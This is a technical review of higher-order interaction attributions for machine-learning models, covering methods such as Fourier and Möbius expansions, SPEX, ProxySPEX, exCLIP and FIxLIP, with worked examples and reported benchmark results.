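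A single word's Fourier coefficient has the opposite sign from the word's average effect on the output. Keeping "impress" changes its factor from +1 to −1, so a coefficient of −1.875 means that the word raises the output by 3.75 on average, which is its Banzhaf value. In general, the Banzhaf interaction index of T is (−2)^|T| × F(T), which gives 4 × 1.375 = 5.5 for "never" and "fails". A Fourier coefficient therefore reflects an interaction averaged over all contexts, while the Möbius coefficient of 4 for the same pair describes their interaction when "impress" is absent.

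The last column shows the share of the variation in the eight outputs that each term explains, which is its squared coefficient divided by the sum of all the squared coefficients except the constant's. Adding the shares gives R², which is 0.66 for the single words and 0.98 with the pairs, the same as for the equal-weight fits of order 1 and 2. Keeping only the constant and the terms for "impress", "never" and the pair "never" and "fails" gives an R² of 0.92. A value function is sparse if, as here, a few coefficients explain most of the variation.

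Kang and colleagues had tried the same idea with Möbius coefficients in 2024. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) lists that method beside SPEX as a way to avoid enumeration, but Kang and colleagues report that it fails in practice because it amplifies noise. The Möbius coefficient of a triple adds and subtracts eight outputs without dividing the result. If each output has an independent error of 0.1, the coefficient has an error of about 0.28. The Fourier coefficient of the three words averages the same eight outputs, so its error is about 0.035.

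Order means the same thing in both expansions, since a model with no non-zero Möbius coefficients for sets of more than k inputs has no non-zero Fourier coefficients for such sets either. But the number of non-zero coefficients can differ greatly. The earlier model with a single four-way interaction has one non-zero Möbius coefficient and 16 non-zero Fourier coefficients, each of magnitude 1/16.

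### Why the Shapley value needs only odd-sized terms

Kang and colleagues derive a formula for the Shapley value of feature i from the Fourier coefficients:

φᵢ = −2 × Σ F(T) / |T|, summed over the sets T that contain i and have an odd number of members.

For "never" this gives −2 × (−0.875 − 0.375/3) = 2, the same value as before. The coefficient of the pair "never" and "fails" explains 28% of the variation in the outputs, but the calculation does not use it.

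*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a symmetry. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a set and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between the two. A Fourier term is even if its set has an even number of inputs and odd otherwise.

The even part has no effect because its contributions cancel when each ordering of the features is paired with its reverse. If feature i enters after the set T in one ordering, it enters after every feature outside T except i itself in the reverse. For an even function, the two resulting changes in output are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the average over all orderings is zero.

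This is consistent with Harsanyi's result that the Shapley value gives each member of a pair half of the pair's Möbius coefficient. A Möbius pair effect of 4 adds 1 to the constant Fourier coefficient, −1 to each single-word coefficient and 1 to the pair coefficient. The two single-word coefficients account for the full 4 in the Shapley values, 2 for each word.

### Masks built from an error-correcting code

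With 1,000 features, there are too many masks to average over all of them. SPEX runs the model on a small, structured selection of masks and works out the large coefficients from the outputs. The three-word example illustrates the idea.

Suppose we always keep or mask "never" and "fails" together. Four masks remain, with outputs of 0, 1, 3 and 7. Applying the Fourier formula to these four outputs gives four numbers, each the sum of two of the original coefficients. Then we run the same masks again, but keep "never" where we had masked it and mask it where we had kept it. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains "never".

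| Coefficients in the sum | Sum | Sum with "never" reversed |
|---|---|---|
| none; never and fails | 2.75 | 0 |
| never; fails | −1.25 | 0.5 |
| impress; all three words | −2.25 | −1.5 |
| never and impress; fails and impress | 0.75 | 0 |

In the third row, the sum stays negative, so the larger coefficient must belong to a set without "never", which leaves only "impress". That coefficient is the average of the two sums, −1.875. In the second row, the sign changes, so the larger coefficient belongs to "never". The other two rows each contain two coefficients of equal size, so the signs of the sums don't show which coefficient belongs to which set.

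This small example uses all eight masks, so it saves no runs. For a long text, SPEX connects each word at random to some of eight imaginary switches, and their settings determine which words it keeps. The eight switches have 256 settings, which give 256 masks and 256 sums. Each sum mixes an enormous number of coefficients, but if only a hundred or so are large, many sums contain just one large coefficient.

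SPEX must still identify the set that each of these coefficients belongs to. For a text of 1,000 words, reversing one word at a time would take 1,000 rounds. SPEX instead reverses groups of words, and the sign of each coefficient shows whether its set contains an odd or an even number of the group's members. The groups come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code that engineers use to find and repair a few damaged positions in a long message. Here, the BCH decoder finds a few interacting words in a long text. For a text of this length, 55 groups are enough to identify any set of up to five words.

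Smaller coefficients in the same sum can make some of the signs wrong. For the basic decoder, the number of set members plus the number of wrong signs must be at most five, so it can recover a set of three words despite two wrong signs. Kang and colleagues also use a refinement that treats a sign as doubtful when its sum is close to zero.

SPEX repeats this with three different random connections between words and switches. After finding a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every sum containing it, which may leave another coefficient dominant in one of those sums. It continues until it finds no more. A text of 1,000 words takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs, including the round in which nothing is reversed, and a text of 12 to 36 words takes 21,504. The number of runs thus grows slowly with the length of the text, but for 12 words it exceeds the 4,096 possible masks, so SPEX is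 useful only for longer inputs.

The coefficients that SPEX finds form a surrogate, a simple function that approximates the model's output on masked inputs. The surrogate can be converted into Shapley values, Möbius coefficients or any of the interaction indices without running the model again. In a poster, Kang and colleagues give an example for "never fails to impress". Its terms include −0.45 for "never", −0.61 for "fails", 0.70 for the pair and 0.97 for "never", "fails" and "impress" together. If each term counts only when all its words are present, the listed terms sum to 0.44 for the full sentence and to −0.25 without "never".

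### How much higher orders add

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks:

- Sentiment: 160 film reviews, with words as features and a DistilBERT classifier as the model.
- HotpotQA: 100 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as features.
- DROP: 100 questions that require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage, with words as features.

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered the questions in the last two. The table shows the average R², computed for each input on 10,000 random masks that the methods had not used. The Banzhaf column is an additive fit, and the next three columns are Faith-Banzhaf fits of higher order.

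| Task and number of features | SHAP | Banzhaf | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment, 16–31 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – | 0.97 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 | −0.25 | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 |
| Sentiment, 64–127 | −1.17 | 0.66 | – | – | – | 0.87 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 | −17.31 | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 |
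| HotpotQA, 8–15 | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | −0.31 | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 |
| DROP, 32–63 | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | −0.23 | 0.48 | – | – | – | 0.55 |

For short film reviews, most of the gain comes from moving to order 2. For the shortest HotpotQA inputs, orders 3 and 4 also add a good deal, as expected for questions whose answers depend on several sentences.

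SPEX is slightly less faithful than the best Faith-Banzhaf fit on HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 63 sentences. Its advantage is that it still works on inputs too long for other interaction methods. Even there, its lead over the additive fit can be small. On the longest DROP passages, SPEX explains 55% of the variation, compared with 48% for the additive fit.

The SHAP column is only weak evidence against Shapley values because, as Kang and colleagues note, they are meant to add up to the full output, not to predict outputs for masked inputs. The Banzhaf column better measures what order 1 can achieve on this test, because its scores are fit to random masks like those used in the test.

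People have labelled the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question, so the methods can also be compared with human judgement. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and calculated what share of the sentences in them were labelled. SPEX's share was higher than that of third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf by 8.8 percentage points with 1,344 model runs, 9.2 points with 5,376 and 6.2 points with 21,504.

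In one example, the question was which day of the week a magazine comes out, and the magazine was identified only by its nomination of the actor George Rainsford for an award. One sentence names the award, the next identifies the magazine behind it, and a third gives Tuesday as the day the magazine goes on sale. SPEX picked out these three sentences, from 128, as the most important interaction of order 3. The recovery rate is a weaker test of interactions than this example, since a "set" of one labelled sentence gets a perfect score.

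### The altered trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. Kang and colleagues changed the story so that the trolley is heading away from the people and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, whether it was true or false that one should not pull the lever. The answer is plainly "true", but the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

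SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative four-way interaction among those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". These words are typical of the original puzzle, so Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been responding to the familiar version.

Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations in a follow-up, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*. Replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" and "streetcar" hardly changed the answers, but replacing all four words with synonyms almost eliminated the error. This is good evidence that the single-word scores suggested the wrong remedy. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would be a useful further test of whether the error depends on all four words.

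A Llama model with 3 billion parameters also failed the puzzle, with an accuracy of 11.8%, but apparently for a different reason. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which mentions the muscle strain. That sentence gives an extra reason not to pull the lever, so it should make the right answer easier to reach, but deleting it raised the accuracy to 20.8%.

### ProxySPEX: using the smaller sets to find the larger ones

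SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number about tenfold by also using the fact that when a large set of inputs has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too.

To measure this, they list the sets with the k largest Fourier coefficients and remove one member at a time from each. For each set, they find the fraction of the resulting smaller sets that are also on the list, then average these fractions. In the three-word example with k = 4, the list contains "impress", the empty set, the pair "never" and "fails", and "never". The pair scores ½ because "never" is on the list but "fails" is not. The other three sets score 1, so the measure is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4, or 87.5%. For 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, the measure was consistently above 80%.

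Part of this regularity comes from the Fourier expansion itself. The model that responds only to four features together would score 100%, because all 16 subsets have coefficients of the same size, even though none of the smaller sets has any effect alone. So a high score is not evidence that a model builds its large interactions from separate smaller ones. The regularity does make large interactions easier to find, because each of the four features then changes the output on average.

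Decision trees suit this structure. A tree splits the masks by whether one word is present, then splits each group by another word, so it builds up to a large interaction through smaller ones. ProxySPEX runs the language model on random masks, then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs, as a proxy for the model. In gradient boosting, each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

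ProxySPEX computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, from the leaves upwards. At a split on feature i, each set of features gets the average of its coefficients in the two branches, and the same set with i added gets half their difference. ProxySPEX then keeps only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full list on film reviews and captioned images.

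Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, an additive fit with a penalty that sets many scores to zero. On four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful for the same number of runs, and it kept improving with more runs after LASSO had stopped. Compared with SPEX, ProxySPEX reduced the total time by less than it reduced the number of runs, because training the trees also takes time. It was about three times as fast as SPEX on the film reviews and five times as fast on the captioned images, where each model run takes longer.

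### Training images and attention heads

The definition of order applies to any units that can be removed, not only to parts of an input, because one can define a value function for them. Butler and colleagues did so for training data and for parts of a network.

In the first case, the features were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The value v(S) is the margin by which a network trained only on the images in S scores the correct class of a test image above the highest-scoring wrong class. Each value of v requires training a new network, so Butler and colleagues reused 300,000 networks that other researchers had already trained, each on a random half of the images. At order 2, the training images form about 1.25 billion pairs, far too many to score individually.

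For 60 test images, Butler and colleagues looked for the strongest synergies and redundancies among training images. Redundant images tended to be near-duplicates, while synergies often involved different classes. In one case, a sports car with a low chassis, a boxy yellow truck and a red delivery van with a stripe together helped the network recognise a car that shared all three traits. They explain these examples by looking at the pictures, and they concede that their rule for choosing synergies sometimes picks redundant images. Retraining without the selected images would be a stronger test.

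In the second case, the features were attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between words. Butler and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They took three neighbouring layers at a time, which gave 96 features, and defined v(S) as the accuracy on 120 history questions when all heads in those layers except the ones in S were set to zero. Measuring 5,000 random subsets took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

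They used the resulting scores to decide which heads to remove. On 111 other history questions, the networks pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than both those pruned with LASSO and the best of 5,000 random choices. In early layers, heads contributed almost independently, so scores of order 1 described them well. Interactions mattered more in later layers and occurred mostly between heads in the same layer. With 111 questions, one answer changes the accuracy by almost a percentage point, and all the questions come from a single subject, so the pattern may not hold for other tasks.

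### ProxySHAP and the sampling cost of order

ProxySPEX calculates the interactions of its trees, which may differ from those of the model. If the trees cannot imitate the model perfectly, the error remains even after running the model on every mask. In May 2026, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* introduced ProxySHAP, which adds a correction. Because interaction indices are linear, a set's score in the model equals its score in the trees plus its score in the residual, the difference between the model and the trees. ProxySHAP computes the tree score exactly and estimates the residual score from the same masks, using the SHAP-IQ estimator.

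ProxySHAP also computes the first part differently. Extracting Fourier coefficients can take time exponential in the depth of a tree, so ProxySHAP goes through the leaves instead. Each leaf contributes only to sets whose features all appear on the path to it, and a closed formula gives the contribution.

The correction does not always help. For masks drawn with every size equally likely, the study proves that the variance of the SHAP-IQ estimator is at most proportional to

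- log n / B for single features
- n^(k−1) / B for sets of k ≥ 2 features,

where B is the number of model runs. The bound also grows with the square of the largest output, so the correction causes less trouble when the trees leave only a small residual.

The power of n appears because some of the masks that matter for a given set are extremely rare. For a pair among 100 features, the Shapley interaction index gives 1/99 of its weight to the context in which the other 98 are absent, so the output with only that pair present matters a good deal. But a random draw produces that mask only about once in 500,000 draws, and the corresponding mask for a triple about once in 16 million. When such a mask occurs, the estimator multiplies the model's output by a very large factor, which makes the estimate unstable.

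With 100 features and 10,000 runs, n^(k−1)/B is 0.01 for pairs and 1 for triples. The study therefore recommends the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1). Otherwise, accepting the small bias of the uncorrected trees is better. The theorem assumes that the residual does not depend on the sampled masks, which isn't strictly true here because the same masks also train the trees. But the experiments followed the same pattern, with the correction helping less and sometimes increasing the error when there were more features or higher orders.

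Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had smaller errors than ProxySPEX when few model runs were available, and smaller errors than KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, when many were. These were errors in the interaction scores, whereas the tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX had measured how well the scores predict outputs. Many of the models for tabular data were boosted trees, which a boosted-tree proxy can imitate well, but the advantage persisted for other kinds of model, including language models and graph neural networks.

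### Higher orders as a route to order 1

OddSHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues built on the symmetry between odd and even terms, returns only Shapley values. Like PolySHAP, it uses interactions to estimate them more accurately. It runs the model on pairs of complementary masks and subtracts one output from the other, which removes the even part. It then trains boosted trees to find the most important odd-sized sets and fits those sets together with the single features, leaving out even-sized sets such as pairs.

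The table shows the mean squared error in millionths, with about 100 model runs per feature. The additive fit is LeverageSHAP, a refined version of KernelSHAP.

| Method | Film reviews, 14 words | Photographs, 16 patches | Cancer data, 30 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive fit | 77 | 35 | 32 |
| Boosted trees with correction | 31 | 10 | 300 |
| Fixed design, no interactions above order 4 | 1,600 | 530 | 0.64 |
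| OddSHAP | 46 | 13 | 4.2 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank of the eleven methods over eight tasks, although another method beat it in each column shown here. With 10,000 runs, adding about 1,000 interactions to the fit reduced the error at least sixfold compared with the additive version. Adding many more raised the error again because the fit began to follow noise.

The method in the third row treats every interaction of five or more features as zero. It is extremely accurate on the cancer data, where the model is an ensemble of trees, but very inaccurate on the two neural networks, which suggests that those networks have large interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed this with a separate estimate.

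### When the interactions are not sparse

That result bears on the central assumption of SPEX and ProxySPEX that a few small sets account for most of the output. Kang and colleagues state that SPEX can fail if this assumption does not hold.

Several studies of language models support the assumption. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduced a model's outputs on all masked versions of an input with little error. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which interactions must be sparse. Two of these conditions are that the network does not rely on extremely large interactions and that its average output does not fall too sharply as more of the input is masked. The study found sparse interactions in all twelve model-dataset combinations it shows.

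However, checking the outputs on every mask is possible only for short inputs, and SPEX is meant for long ones, where the evidence is more mixed. For the longest film reviews, SPEX found an average of 82 coefficients, fewer than one for every twelve words, and they explained 71% of the variation. The other 29% could come from a few sets that SPEX missed or from many small effects that no short list could capture.

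ProxySPEX also assumes that large interactions are accompanied by interactions among their subsets. Butler and colleagues tested it on an artificial function made of ten Fourier terms, each for a random set of five features, with no terms for smaller sets. The boosted trees did poorly. In such a function, fixing one feature as present or absent, or even four of a set's five, does not change the average output, so a tree has no signal for choosing its first splits. The error-correcting code in SPEX identifies a set without needing its subsets, which makes SPEX the safer choice if one suspects such a structure and has enough compute for the runs.

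Even an accurate list can be hard to use. Two hundred coefficients are few compared with the number of possible sets, but they are a lot to read, and many overlap. Converting them to Möbius coefficients makes each one easier to interpret but can lengthen the list, since a Fourier term for five features affects the Möbius coefficients of all 31 non-empty subsets of those features. Kang et al. and Butler et al. both name this difficulty as a limitation and call for better visualisations.

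For some purposes, a computer can process the list instead. Butler and colleagues used an optimisation program to search the surrogate for the few features whose joint removal would change the output most. On all four datasets, removing these features changed the real model's output more than removing those with the largest LASSO scores. The user sees only a short list of words or sentences, as with an attribution of order 1, but the choice accounts for their interactions.

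## Pair scores for image–text similarity

SPEX has to search a long text for the interactions that matter. In a model that compares two inputs, we already know that many of them are between a part of one input and a part of the other. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, takes an image and a caption and returns a number for how well they match. To explain a high score, we need to know which part of the image matched which word. That explanation is a list of pairs, so it requires an attribution of order 2.

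### How a dot product splits into pairs

CLIP is a dual encoder. One network turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a second network does the same for the caption. The networks exchange no information. The model then compares the two embeddings by taking their dot product, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.

Suppose, in an invented example, that each embedding is simply the sum of one vector per part. The image has a dog patch with the vector (2, 0) and a ball patch with the vector (0, 1). The caption has the word "dog" with the vector (2, −1) and the word "ball" with the vector (−1, 3). The image embedding is (2, 1), the caption embedding is (1, 2), and their dot product is 4. Multiplying out the two sums gives

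(Σ gᵢ) · (Σ hⱼ) = Σ gᵢ · hⱼ,

where the sum on the right runs over every pair of a patch i and a word j. If absent parts count as zero, patches without words have a similarity of 0, and so do words without patches. The products on the right are therefore the Möbius coefficients of the pairs, and all other coefficients are zero. The table lists them, along with those of a second model that matches the parts the wrong way round.

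| Pair | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| dog patch, "dog" | 4 | 0 |
| dog patch, "ball" | −2 | 2 |
| ball patch, "dog" | −1 | 3 |
| ball patch, "ball" | 3 | −1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

The Shapley value splits each pair's score equally between the patch and the word. In both models, each patch gets 1, "dog" gets 1.5 and "ball" gets 0.5. An attribution of order 1 therefore can't distinguish a model that matches the dog with "dog" from one that matches the dog with "ball".

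Real encoders are more complicated. CLIP uses cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both embeddings, and each length depends on several parts. In the first model, the cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. Keeping one pair at a time gives cosines of 0.89, −0.32, −0.45 and 0.95, which sum to 1.08. Interactions among three or four parts account for the remaining −0.28. The encoders also mix information between patches and between words before they produce an embedding, so no part has a fixed vector.

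### Visual search

*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways to explain why a search engine returned one picture as similar to another. A first-order explanation keeps the query image whole, masks parts of the retrieved image and computes Shapley values, producing a heatmap of what mattered in the retrieved image. A second-order explanation masks parts of both images and computes Shapley–Taylor scores for pairs of parts, showing which region of one picture corresponds to which region of the other.

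For one type of network, the pair scores have an exact formula. Many image networks end with a grid of locations, each with its own vector, and average these vectors to get the embedding. If the model compares two such averages with a dot product, the score for location p in the query and location q in the result is

(1/N²) × (x_p − a_p) · (y_q − b_q),

where N is the number of locations in each grid, x and y are the vectors of the two images, and a and b are the vectors of the baselines. With baselines of zero, this is the plain product of the two vectors, which earlier vision systems had already used to match points between images.

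The choice of baseline changes what the explanation shows. When Hamilton and colleagues explained why two pictures of guitar players were similar, the first-order heatmap highlighted the guitar. When they used the second-best search result, a picture of a guitar, as the baseline, the heatmap highlighted the player instead, because the player was the reason the first result ranked higher.

The exact formula no longer holds for cosine similarity, so they also devised a regression. It fits a polynomial with single and pair terms to the outputs on masked inputs, and weights each set S of kept parts by

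w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × C(|S|, 2) × (n − |S|) ].

This is the KernelSHAP weight with |S| replaced by the number of pairs in S. A set with one member contains no pairs, so its weight is infinite and the regression must fit it exactly. The single-feature scores are therefore Möbius coefficients, as Shapley–Taylor requires. In tests on random networks with 15 inputs, the regression needed about a tenth as many model runs as sampling did.

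To test the pair scores, Hamilton and colleagues chose an object in the query, used the scores to find its counterpart in the result, and masked everything else in both images. If the scores are right, the model's similarity score for the two masked images should still be high. On the Pascal VOC photographs, the second-order version of KernelSHAP reached similarities of 0.54 to 0.77, depending on the network, and an adapted older method called SBSM reached 0.48 to 0.74. The gap was larger when they used the scores to transfer an object's outline from one image to the other. Overlap with the true outline was 0.66 to 0.69 for the KernelSHAP version and 0.54 to 0.57 for SBSM.

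### exCLIP: Integrated Gradients inside each encoder

The exact formula works only for encoders that produce one vector per location and average them at the end. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) derives pair scores for any differentiable dual encoder. Later papers call this method exCLIP.

They treat the whole image a as one feature and the whole caption b as another, and begin with the discrete derivative of that pair:

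f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′).

The baselines are a black image a′ and a row of padding tokens b′. Since f is the dot product of an image embedding g and a caption embedding h, the expression equals

[g(a) − g(a′)] · [h(b) − h(b′)].

Each bracket is the change in one embedding between the baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients can divide each number in that change among the features of the input, which gives every patch and every word its own vector. The change in each embedding is then the sum of these vectors, and the dot product splits into pairs as in the example of the dog and the ball. If Jₖᵢ is the average slope of the k-th embedding number in image feature i along the line from a′ to a, and Kₖⱼ is the same for caption feature j, the pair's score is

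Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − a′ᵢ)(bⱼ − b′ⱼ) × Σ JₖᵢKₖⱼ, summed over k.

Because neither encoder depends on the other's input, the method needs only first derivatives, whereas Integrated Hessians needs second derivatives. The scores always sum to the discrete derivative, which approximately equals the similarity itself only if the other three terms are close to zero.

Moeller and colleagues start from a late hidden layer instead of the raw input because this takes much less computation. By that layer, each word's position also holds information from the surrounding words, so a score for "dog" may partly reflect those words.

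The scores were tested on photographs in which people had drawn boxes around objects named in the caption. A method succeeds if the patch with the highest score for the object's name lies inside the box. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, for an OpenAI CLIP model.

| Method | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| Products of final patch and word vectors | 21.4 | 23.3 |
| Products of hidden patch and word vectors | 38.1 | 37.4 |
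| InteractionLIME, a fit to masked inputs | 34.9 | 33.1 |
| Interaction-CAM, a simpler gradient method | 54.6 | 51.4 |
| exCLIP | 79.0 | 72.1 |

Plain products do poorly here, although they are exact for a network with average pooling. CLIP was trained to match whole embeddings, which doesn't require the vector at a patch's position to match the word for what the patch shows.

Moeller and colleagues selected COCO photographs that show two different objects, each once. The score between an object's name and its own box was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between its name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6%. A mismatch thus often lowers CLIP's similarity score instead of leaving it unchanged. When the researchers replaced an object in 100 captions with a plausible but wrong one, both the similarity and the score between the object's name and the box fell about 95% of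 the time.

The method also revealed weaknesses in the models. In a CLIP model trained on the public LAION dataset, the share of positive scores that fell inside the box averaged 92% for sheep but only 7% for snowboards. About half of the worst failures in three models involved scenes such as bathrooms and offices, where the same objects usually appear together. Training on thousands of pictures that show sinks and mirrors together may do little to teach a model to tell them apart.

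### FIxLIP: masking both inputs

exCLIP scores only pairs of a patch and a word. It has no scores for single patches, or for two words that matter in combination. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, include all of these in a method they call FIxLIP. It masks patches and words at random and fits a polynomial with a constant, single terms and pair terms to the resulting similarities.

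Each patch or word stays in the input with probability p. At p = 0.5 the fit is Faith-Banzhaf, which gives every mask equal weight. A higher p gives more weight to inputs that are nearly complete, which may be more realistic, because a picture with half its patches blacked out can be hard to recognise. The fit with p = 0.7 described the model better when little of the input was missing, and the fit with p = 0.3 did so when most of it was.

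The independent masking also greatly reduces computation. Encoding 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions takes 2,000 encoder runs, and comparing every image with every caption then gives a million similarities. These are less informative than a million independent ones, since each masked image appears in a thousand of them. The bounds that Baniecki and colleagues prove imply that, for estimating the error of the fit, they are equivalent to between 500 and a million independent samples. In practice, the shortcut made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about five times faster. Baniecki and colleagues chose Banzhaf weights partly to allow this shortcut, since it is unknown whether Shapley weights can be separated into an image part and a text part.

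To draw a heatmap, a reader can convert the pair scores back to order 1. Each feature's new score is its single score plus p times the sum of its pair scores. In the dog-and-ball example, p = 0.5 gives the dog patch a score of 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1, which equals its Shapley value.

The number of pairs is still a problem when images are divided into smaller patches. An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens give a CLIP model 25,425 pairs. FIxLIP then either scores only the 5,880 patch–token pairs or first uses single-feature scores to choose 72 promising features, much as Dhamdhere and colleagues did with words.

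In one example, a photograph's caption mentions a doll and two parking meters, and the strongest pair joined the word "doll" to a patch containing the printed word "dollar". A heatmap could have highlighted that patch, but would not have shown that it matched "doll".

### Attention scores as pairs of internal features

Language models also contain dot products of this kind. An attention head determines how much one position in a text draws on another by comparing a query vector from the first position with a key vector from the second. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split this comparison into pairs of internal features rather than pairs of words. These features are directions in the model's activations that respond to recognisable concepts.

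The activations at each position can be written as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error term. The attention score is linear in each of the two activations, so it splits exactly into a sum over pairs of terms, one from the query position and one from the key position.

In one test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier method had shown that the model copied the name from its first occurrence, but not why it attended to that word. The pair scores suggest that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues then removed the feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the key side of those heads, and the model predicted generic aunt names instead. This is stronger evidence than the scores alone because it confirms that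 the model used the feature.

The pairs explain the attention score but not the final amount of attention. The amount a position receives also depends on the scores at other positions, so it may be large because those scores are low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

Others have since built on the same structure. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the joint space of queries and keys into a few interpretable components. Attention scores are high when a query and a key align in one of these components. A later article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread applies the pair decomposition to a head that connects "gleam" with the line ending after "dream". One of the features involved represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line.

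### The Metagame: from any order-1 method to order 2

The methods for dual encoders use the dot product. In May 2026, three of the researchers behind FIxLIP introduced the Metagame, which needs no particular model structure. Baniecki and colleagues start with any first-order attribution method and measure how much each feature contributes to another feature's score.

Let φᵢ(S) be the score that the method gives feature i when only the features in S are present. For a fixed i, define a new value function on the other features:

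νᵢ(S) = φᵢ(S ∪ {i}).

The directed pair score φ(j→i) is the Shapley value of feature j in this game, and it measures the effect of j on the attribution of i. Feature i's score for itself, φ(i→i), is νᵢ(∅), the attribution of i when all other features are absent.

In the three-word example, with the Shapley value as the starting method, νᵢ for "never" is −1 when the word is alone, 1 with "fails", −1 with "impress" and 2 with both. Adding "fails" raises the score by 2 if it enters first and by 3 if it enters second, so its contribution is the average, 2.5. Adding "impress" raises the score by 0 or 1, so its contribution is 0.5. The same calculation applies to the other two words.

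| Attribution of | By itself | From "never" | From "fails" | From "impress" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | −1 | – | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| fails | −2 | 2.5 | – | 0.5 | 1 |
| impress | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 4 |

The totals are the original Shapley values. This works for any starting method, and the proof takes two steps. By the completeness of the Shapley value, the contributions of all the other features sum to the difference between νᵢ with everything present and νᵢ with nothing present:

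Σ φ(j→i) = φᵢ − φ(i→i), summed over all j other than i.

Moving φ(i→i) to the left side gives φᵢ. The starting method need not be complete, because the pair scores add up to its scores whether or not those scores add up to the output.

If the starting method is the Shapley value, each directed score is half of the pair's Shapley–Taylor score at order 2. The Shapley value divides an interaction of size m equally among its t features, so feature i gets m/t. This share appears in νᵢ only when the other t − 1 members are all present. The second Shapley value divides it equally among those members, so each gets m/(t(t − 1)). Shapley–Taylor divides m equally among the t(t − 1)/2 pairs, so each pair gets twice as much. The directed scores are therefore the same in both directions, as in the table.

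When Integrated Gradients is the starting method, Sum of Powers adds the two directed scores together. In the earlier example f = x₁ + I, with I = x₁x₂², these scores are I/3 and 2I/3. But removing either feature removes all of I, so neither feature depends more on the other's presence in the model. The asymmetry comes from how Integrated Gradients divides a product, so an arrow describes the attribution, not a causal direction inside the model.

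### Earlier directed scores

Hausken and Mohr had already proposed a directed score in 2001, which they defined as the value of one player to another. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this score is the recursive Shapley value, so it has the same leakage. The Metagame avoids this leakage by keeping feature i present throughout.

The bivariate Shapley value of Masoomi and colleagues (2022) also uses a game for each feature i. The game's value is the model's output if i is present and 0 otherwise. Lu and colleagues (2023) instead average discrete derivatives and divide the result between the two directions, with no scores for single features. The table compares these methods on x₁ + I at the input (1, 3), where I is 9 and the output is 10.

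| Method | 1 by itself | 2 by itself | 2→1 | 1→2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausken and Mohr | 3.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Bivariate Shapley | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Lu and colleagues | – | – | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Metagame with Shapley | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Metagame with Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Metagame with gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 9 | 18 |

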